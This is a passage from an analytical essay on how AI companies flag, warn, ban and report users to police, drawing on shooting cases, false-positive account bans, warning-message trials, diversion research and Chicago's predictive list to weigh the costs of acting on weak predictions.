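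Two later developments would have made her harder to detect. If she followed ChatGPT's advice, her requests would have looked more like a novelist's, so a flag on them would have been weaker evidence. Her use of ChatGPT also fell sharply after she said she would switch to another model. A system that lowered users' risk scores during quiet periods could have rated her safer while she became more dangerous. OpenAI cites the fall in use to rebut the claim that its updates made violent content easier to get, but the fall isn't evidence that her interest in violence had faded.

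The case also shows that one person's history can be split across accounts. Her first account was flagged, but the account she had at the time of the attack was her second, which may have had no flags.

In another case, some of the requests looked much less alarming. Before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. Mother Jones, citing the TV station WCTV, reports that three minutes before the shooting began, he also asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. A student trying to avoid a lunch queue could ask the first question, and a new gun owner could ask the second. But he had also asked what happens to school shooters in court and had mentioned suicidal thoughts, so the requests were more worrying together than separately.

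Nobody has reported how many other students have asked a similar combination of questions. OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the attack. It has not said publicly whether its systems had flagged the account before then.

### What hindsight adds

OpenAI's reviewers could not know that the Tumbler Ridge user would later kill eight people. They had to compare her with other users who had written about gun violence, most of whom presumably never attacked anyone. To judge whether the decision was reasonable, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts the company banned that year.

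Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts for similar content, and one of the users carried out a mass shooting. With the invented costs used earlier for a mass attack, a police report is worthwhile if the risk is at least about 1 in 4,000. The risk for each account would be 1 in 1,000, so OpenAI should have reported all of them. If it had banned 100,000 such accounts, the risk would be 1 in 100,000, too low to justify reporting everyone. Reviewers would then have needed something that set the shooter apart from the other users.

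The police had some of that information. Mother Jones reports that officers had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and that they had once confiscated guns from the house and later returned them. She used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily, which the police knew, and had a history of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios but, as far as anyone has reported, not about the guns or the hospitalization. A referral could have let the police, who didn't know about the scenarios, consider them alongside what they already knew about her.

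But it isn't clear that a referral would have prevented the attack, because the police and mental health services had already intervened more than once. Michael German, a former FBI agent quoted by Mother Jones, points out that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have failed to respond properly to many reports. The value of a referral depends on what the police do with it (*e* in the earlier formula).

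The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT, and it may have made her harder to monitor. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often get around bans and carry on. When someone may be planning violence, closing the account without telling anyone can leave the company unable to see a danger that still exists.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. According to O'Leary's letter, its criteria now allow that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and the company would now refer the June account. OpenAI began revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so the attack can't have prompted the whole change.

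However, O'Leary's statement shows only that the new criteria catch one case whose outcome was already known. Almost any lower threshold would catch more future attackers, but would also lead OpenAI to report more people who would never have attacked anyone. To measure this trade-off, the company could have reviewers who don't know what happened later apply both sets of criteria to a random sample of old accounts it had banned for violence. Even if the sample contained no attackers, the company would learn how much the new criteria increase referrals.

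### Referrals before any attack

The outcome is harder to interpret when a company reports a user who has not attacked anyone. OpenAI cited a case from Brazil as evidence that its referrals work. According to Rijo, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13, 2026, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

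His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversations. The missing replies might show that he was writing a story, that ChatGPT had encouraged him, or that he had continued after it urged him to get help. Because the authorities intervened, nobody can know what he would have done otherwise. The alleged plans were also serious, so even a conviction wouldn't show that minor violations predict violence.

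The example also fits the statistic only loosely. If the man spent 54 days in custody before August 13, he was detained around June 20, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals.

Anthropic has made referrals too. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Florida deputies arrested a woman at home after the company reported a conversation in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (Slashdot, 2026) adds that Anthropic's human reviewers flagged the conversation and that she later mentioned getting a new gun. If true, threat assessors look for this kind of sequence, because the gun is evidence of ability as well as intent. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says she faces a second-degree felony charge.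 If that charge concerns the threat, a conviction would establish that she made it, but not that she would have carried it out.

A man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and the company sent his messages and personal data to the FBI. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). The threat may have been empty, or he may not have started preparing to carry it out.

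The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine police reports that Anthropic had filed in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Such caution may be reasonable when a company's employees are the target, but it means the reports don't show that Anthropic expected violence in all five cases.

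OpenAI's and Anthropic's referrals are hard to compare. OpenAI hasn't published the detailed criteria behind its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic had published no threshold for two referrals it made within six weeks. If one company reports every explicit threat and another reports only those its experts find credible, the first will make more referrals even if its users are no more dangerous.

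Arrests are not a reliable measure of accuracy either. Police may arrest someone for an empty threat, or find nothing at the home of someone who would have bought a gun the following month. It would be better to record what investigators found in every referred case, whether a weapon, a list of targets, signs of surveillance or nothing. Even these records would cover only the people the company reported. To learn whom it missed, the company would also have to check the accounts its reviewers considered but did not refer.

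## The costs of false flags and the trials of early intervention

Many of the people whom AI companies warn, restrict, ban or report would never have harmed anyone. The rule for acting on a weak prediction compares what these people lose with the harm the response prevents. The earlier examples used invented numbers for both. Real cases help show what people lose when they are wrongly flagged, and trials from outside AI give some idea of what acting early achieves.

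### From a warning to a police visit

The main harm of a warning is uncertainty, since the user loses nothing at first. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, horiyuko157 describes getting a warning after using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only for writing web pages. The email didn't identify the request that triggered it. Someone replied that building a web-page editor might have looked like misuse to an automated detector, and that reviewers can't always explain a detection in detail. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another developer no longer knew how to keep building ordinary features such as logins, exports and backups without risking a second warning.

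The next step up is to move the user to a weaker model. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Fable models or Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, the company's coding agent runs it again on the older Opus 4.8. According to Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026), the session then stays on the older model until the user switches back. This does little harm if the user notices. In February 2026, the user who started the *Ask HN* (2026) thread noticed only because Codex had become slow and its answers felt different. According to the logs, GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone who didn't check the logs might have accepted worse code without knowing why it was worse.

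Losing an account is much more serious, because the user may also lose saved work and a paid subscription. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, xiehysh says that OpenAI closed a ChatGPT Pro account in June 2026 after a team had used Codex to test the security of its own app, and that OpenAI rejected the appeal. A staff member then followed up on the case, but the outcome isn't public. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a customer reports that OpenAI closed an organisation's account after Codex had written commands for moving its own servers. Both reports come from the users themselves, and some people who complain about a ban will have deserved it.

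The company did admit a broader error that autumn. Many people had begun using AI agents for reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. They used a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything to remove tracking and advertising from their televisions, or to revive gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on Koebler's *Reverse Engineer Anything* (2026), reports that some Codex users then received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One user, who had been working on Samsung televisions, said the ban cost about $500, and another lost a four-year-old account.

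An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that the company doesn't forbid reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it closed by mistake or whether it will restore them.

False flags are especially harmful when a company judges whole accounts, because repeated flags for the same harmless work can make a hobbyist look like a persistent offender.

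*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, by Kashmir Hill in the New York Times (2022), describes the best-documented case of a wrong report to the police. A father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as child abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his data. They concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator couldn't reach him to tell him, because he had lost his e-mail address and phone number along with the account. Google still refused to restore the account.

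A police visit can harm someone even if the police don't accuse them of anything. In 2013, Chicago officers visited Robert McDaniel because a computer program had ranked him among the residents most likely to be involved in a shooting. McDaniel had no record of violence, as Matt Stroud reported in *Heat Listed* (2021). He said the attention made people in the neighbourhood think he was an informer, and that this was why he was later shot on two occasions. This is his own explanation, and nobody can check whether he would have been shot without the visit.

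### Identity checks as a remedy

OpenAI had expected some of these errors. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it acknowledged that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted them. It let users verify their identity to get access for riskier work, which is reasonable because the text of a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent.

The check has since become much more demanding. Individuals now need a paid plan, stricter login settings and a physical security key before they can start verifying their identity, according to OpenAI's help page for the programme, now named Daybreak. The company rejects anyone under 18, and the programme isn't available in every region. Support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a customer paying $2,400 a year objected to providing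 government identification and a selfie video.

OpenAI's remedy, verifying users for access, has also had problems. The company found a technical fault in the process and withdrew access from the individual users it affected. It apologised and asked them to apply again, without promising to approve them. The system may still block approved users' requests or send them to a fallback model. The lower of the two access tiers doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra.

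An identity check is only partly a test of intent. It should discourage criminals who fear arrest, because the company learns who they are, but a criminal may use someone else's documents. Honest amateurs may be unable to pass the check or unwilling to take it. A 16-year-old who wants to learn hacking legally can't join, even though many cybercrime suspects are about that age.

OpenAI expects its API safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that can still be a large portion of security work. Suppose security work makes up 1% of requests and the safeguards wrongly interrupt 0.2% of all requests. If all of those errors fall on security work, the safeguards wrongly interrupt a fifth of it.

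### Who gets flagged wrongly, and who stops talking

No large AI company appears to have published how often it wrongly flags accounts in different groups of users, but research on older text classifiers gives some reason for concern. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author wrote in African American English or identified as African American. The labels were part of the problem, since human raters were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the team told them which dialect it was probably in.

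Modern language models use context better than those classifiers did, so the same ratio may not apply to them. But a company that trains or tests a monitor on human labels can reproduce the raters' mistakes, and it won't notice unless it counts errors separately for each group.

Monitoring can also affect people whom nobody flags. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, and most of those readers presumably had ordinary reasons for it. *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes similar caution, such as not changing devices for fear of being falsely flagged and losing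 years of saved chats.

The effect matters most for people who are thinking about harming someone and might accept help. In *Effects of Statutes Requiring Psychiatrists to Report Suspected Sexual Abuse of Children* (1991), Fred Berlin and colleagues studied a Maryland clinic that treated men with sexual disorders. Before the state required psychiatrists to report what patients told them about abuse, patients disclosed about 21 cases a year. Afterwards they disclosed none, and the law didn't lead the clinic to identify any more abused children. The study covered only one clinic and had no comparison group, but a fall from 21 to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

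Griffin Edwards found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits invoke a California ruling on dangerous patients. After that ruling, many US states adopted rules on when therapists must warn a potential victim. Edwards compared homicide rates across states and years, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided the patients who had them. State-level figures can't separate these explanations, and states that adopted a duty may have differed in other ways.

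Nobody has published a comparable study of chatbots. Chatbots differ from therapists, and some users may not know that a person could read their messages, but publicity about referrals will make more of them aware. If the people with the most to hide are the first to stop writing openly, a larger share of the remaining violent talk will come from novelists, jokers and people in distress, and each flag will be weaker evidence than before.

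### Warnings at the moment of a search

The cleanest evidence that a small early response can change behaviour comes from Jeremy Prichard and colleagues in Australia. They couldn't ethically run a website that offered abuse material, so they built fake sites that seemed to offer something close to it.

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022) reports a trial that advertised a fake site promising pornography with performers who had only just reached adulthood. The trial randomly assigned 419 people who tried to enter the site to see either no warning or one of several, such as warnings about harm or about the police tracing visitors. Roughly three-quarters of the people who saw no warning clicked through, compared with about half of those who saw the most effective warnings. In a second trial, reported in *Warning Messages to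 Prevent Illegal Sharing of Sexual Images* (2022), the fake site offered free pornography to people who uploaded sexual images of women. Of the 528 participants, about 60% of those who saw no warning tried to continue, compared with about 40% of those who saw one.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate how many people stopped because of the warning and how many would have stopped anyway. In the first trial, about 50 of every 100 people left after seeing the most effective warnings, but about 25 left without seeing one, so the warnings caused only about half of the departures. Researchers can't make this calculation from the repeat rates that Meta and YouTube have published.

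Both trials measured a single click on a single website. The people who turned back may have searched elsewhere afterward. The sites also offered substitutes for abuse material, and people looking for actual abuse material may be more determined, or more afraid of the police.

A larger project tested a warning on people who were searching for abuse material itself. From March 2022, Pornhub's UK site responded to searches for thousands of banned terms with a warning and a chatbot named reThink, which pointed users to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, two British charities that work against child sexual abuse, developed the chatbot. Joel Scanlan and colleagues at the University of Tasmania, including Prichard, reported the results in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024).

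The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times in the first 18 months. Users asked it for more information 1,656 times and clicked through to the helpline's website 490 times, and the helpline received about 68 calls and chats as a result. In about 82% of the sessions where a search triggered the chatbot, the user made no second search of that kind. Such searches on the UK site also declined over the period.

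Only about 1 display in 5,700 led to a click through to the helpline's website, and 1 in 41,000 to a call or chat. Because the chatbot costs little to display, even 68 contacts could justify it if a few prevented abuse. But every UK user got the chatbot, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group. Some of the 82% had probably typed the term by accident or out of curiosity, and others may have worked out which words to avoid. The decline over time is better evidence of an effect, although it would also appear if users had moved to another site.

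### OpenAI's warnings and 24-hour pauses

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar response in ChatGPT, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When a user tries to find material that sexualises children, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps the support available. Repeated attempts may lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

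Seeking such material is serious misuse, so this isn't an early response to a minor violation. But it does replace an immediate ban with a graded response, and OpenAI designed it with people who know the earlier research, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Scanlan. Newsroom America adds that Scanlan independently evaluated "a trial of deterrent messages", which Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes as a trial of the messages now in ChatGPT. Neither source gives any results.

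To find out whether the warnings work, OpenAI would have to compare groups of users who got different responses. It could refuse every request, as it already does, and randomly assign users to different wordings or different lengths of pause. Nobody would receive abuse material as part of the experiment. OpenAI would then need to count, for each group:

- new attempts over at least six months, using a classifier that it doesn't change during the trial
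- visits and calls to the support services
- users who stop using ChatGPT altogether
- returns under other accounts
- later evidence of abuse from outside the company, such as a conviction

The trial would also need to be large. Suppose 20% of users try again after a warning alone, and a 24-hour pause reduces this to 18%. OpenAI would need about 6,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the outcome were a confirmed contact offence and the pause cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, OpenAI would need about 47,000 users in each group, and far more if most offences never came to light.

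Moves to other services are the hardest to count. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. If the privacy rules allowed it, researchers could use those signals to check whether people who stopped misusing ChatGPT had just moved to another service.

### Courts, diversion and a list in Chicago

Warnings are cheap and mild. The evidence on harsher responses is less encouraging, at least for people who have done something minor.

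Anthony Petrosino, Carolyn Turpin-Petrosino and Sarah Guckenburg reviewed 29 trials with 7,304 young people in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (2010). Researchers had assigned them, at random or nearly so, either to formal processing in the juvenile justice system or to diversion, which meant release, sometimes with a referral to counselling or another service. Formal processing did not reduce later offending on average, and seemed to increase it slightly. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation. If 40% of diverted teenagers reoffended, about 45% of those formally processed would. Diversion's advantage was largest when it included a service.

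This supports labelling theory more strongly than the studies of criminal careers could, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the courts got the worse teenagers. But the trials mostly concerned low-level offences, so the result doesn't apply to someone planning a massacre. A chatbot ban is also much milder than a court case and leaves no criminal record. For chatbots, the trials are at most a reason not to assume that a firmer response to a minor act will do no harm.

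In 2013, Chicago's police department tried acting on predictions about named people. It drew up a list of 426 residents whom a program rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, largely because the police had arrested them with people who were later murdered, or with those people's associates. In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot by comparing people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, and by examining the citywide trend in homicides.

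Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the citywide trend didn't change. But people on the list were nearly three times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers had used the list to find suspects after a shooting. Police commanders had received little guidance on what else to do with it.

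The list did pick out people at high risk. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year, 3 were on it. About 7 in 1,000 people on the list were killed, compared with 15 in 100,000 across the city of 2.7 million. People on the list were therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be killed, though an estimate based on three deaths is very imprecise. Yet more than 99% of the people on the list weren't killed that year, and the list left out more than 99% of the victims.

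The study can't show whether a better response would have saved lives, because many people on the list apparently received no special attention. An AI company that produces a list of risky accounts without deciding what its staff should do with them could end up in the same position.

### How acting on a signal spoils its measurement

The extra arrests in Chicago may have made the list look better at predicting crime than it was. A response that prevents harm makes a predictor look worse than it is, as with the violence-risk tools.

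In an invented example, a company has 100,000 accounts and flags 1,000 of them. If it did nothing, 100 of the flagged users and 99 of the others would commit serious misuse. A warning would stop 60 of those 100 flagged users. If the company banned them instead, 50 would return under new accounts that it doesn't recognise and commit serious misuse. The table shows what the company would record under three policies.

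| Response to a flag | Serious misuse on flagged accounts | Serious misuse on unflagged accounts | Apparent relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 99 of 99,000 | 100 |
| Warning | 40 of 1,000 | 99 of 99,000 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 of 1,000 | 149 of 99,050 | 0 |

The flag is equally informative in all three rows. With warnings, the 60 users who stopped look the same as false positives. With bans, flagged accounts appear to be the safest on the service, and the 50 returning users make unflagged accounts look more dangerous.

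A company that trained a new model on such records could end up ignoring its best warning signs. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a medical example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A model had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. They died less often because doctors considered them to be in such danger that they often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent these patients home.

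A company can limit the damage and keep acting against dangerous users. It could run a new rule silently for a few months, with its existing safeguards on, and record which accounts the rule would have flagged. Staff would still act on anything that looked urgent, so the most serious cases would remain hard to measure, but the records for minor signals would be much cleaner.

Another method compares accounts just above and just below the threshold for intervention. If accounts with a risk score of 80 or more get a warning, those scoring 79 and 80 should be almost identical apart from the warning. A difference in their later conduct is then probably due to the warning, and researchers can use it to estimate what the warned users would have done without one. This works only close to the threshold, and it fails if users or reviewers can push a score to one side of it. The company must also store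 the score and the response with each flag, since a record of only "no further violations" could mean that the user was harmless, took a warning seriously or had already been banned.

For bans, even these methods need evidence from outside the account, for example from the police, victims or other companies.

### The case for early bans

The best argument for banning people early holds even if predictions are poor. A dangerous user who gets a warning learns that the company has noticed and has time to work out what the filters catch. Graded penalties allow several attempts, and for some weapons a single success is enough. A ban ends the company's help at once. It also makes the user spend time and perhaps money on a new account, which may put off less determined users. The company can't wait for proof in every case, and a wrongly banned customer can appeal or use a competitor.

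How much a ban prevents depends on what the user was getting from the model. A ban may delay someone by months if they need the strongest available model to write an exploit or work out a step in making a pathogen, because the models they can still use are less capable. It does less to stop someone who wants to talk about a school shooting, since they can do that with almost any chatbot or open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

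Honest users also lose access, and some are already moving to models they can run themselves. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted by VPNLab, complains that the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He is buying hardware to run models at home, and recently used one to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a propane tank's gas monitor. When a model runs at home, no company has logs to read and no provider can call the police. If a dangerous user makes the same move, providers can no longer see what that user does, and possibly no safeguard applies.

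A company gains nothing by keeping a risky account open if nobody reads the flags. Keeping it open is defensible when the company withdraws the abilities that could do the most damage, has a competent person review the conversations, and is ready to make a referral if the evidence gets stronger. OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra allow most of these steps. But an employee may then go on reading the private conversations of someone who has done nothing wrong, so the extra monitoring needs an end date and a reason for any renewal.

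An immediate ban is easier to defend when the serious misuse has already happened, as when someone uploads abuse material, defrauds an identifiable victim or opens thousands of fake accounts. Banning someone after two refused requests for malware relies on a prediction that they will do something worse. The evidence from warnings and diversion suggests that clearly explaining the rule is the better first response in that case.
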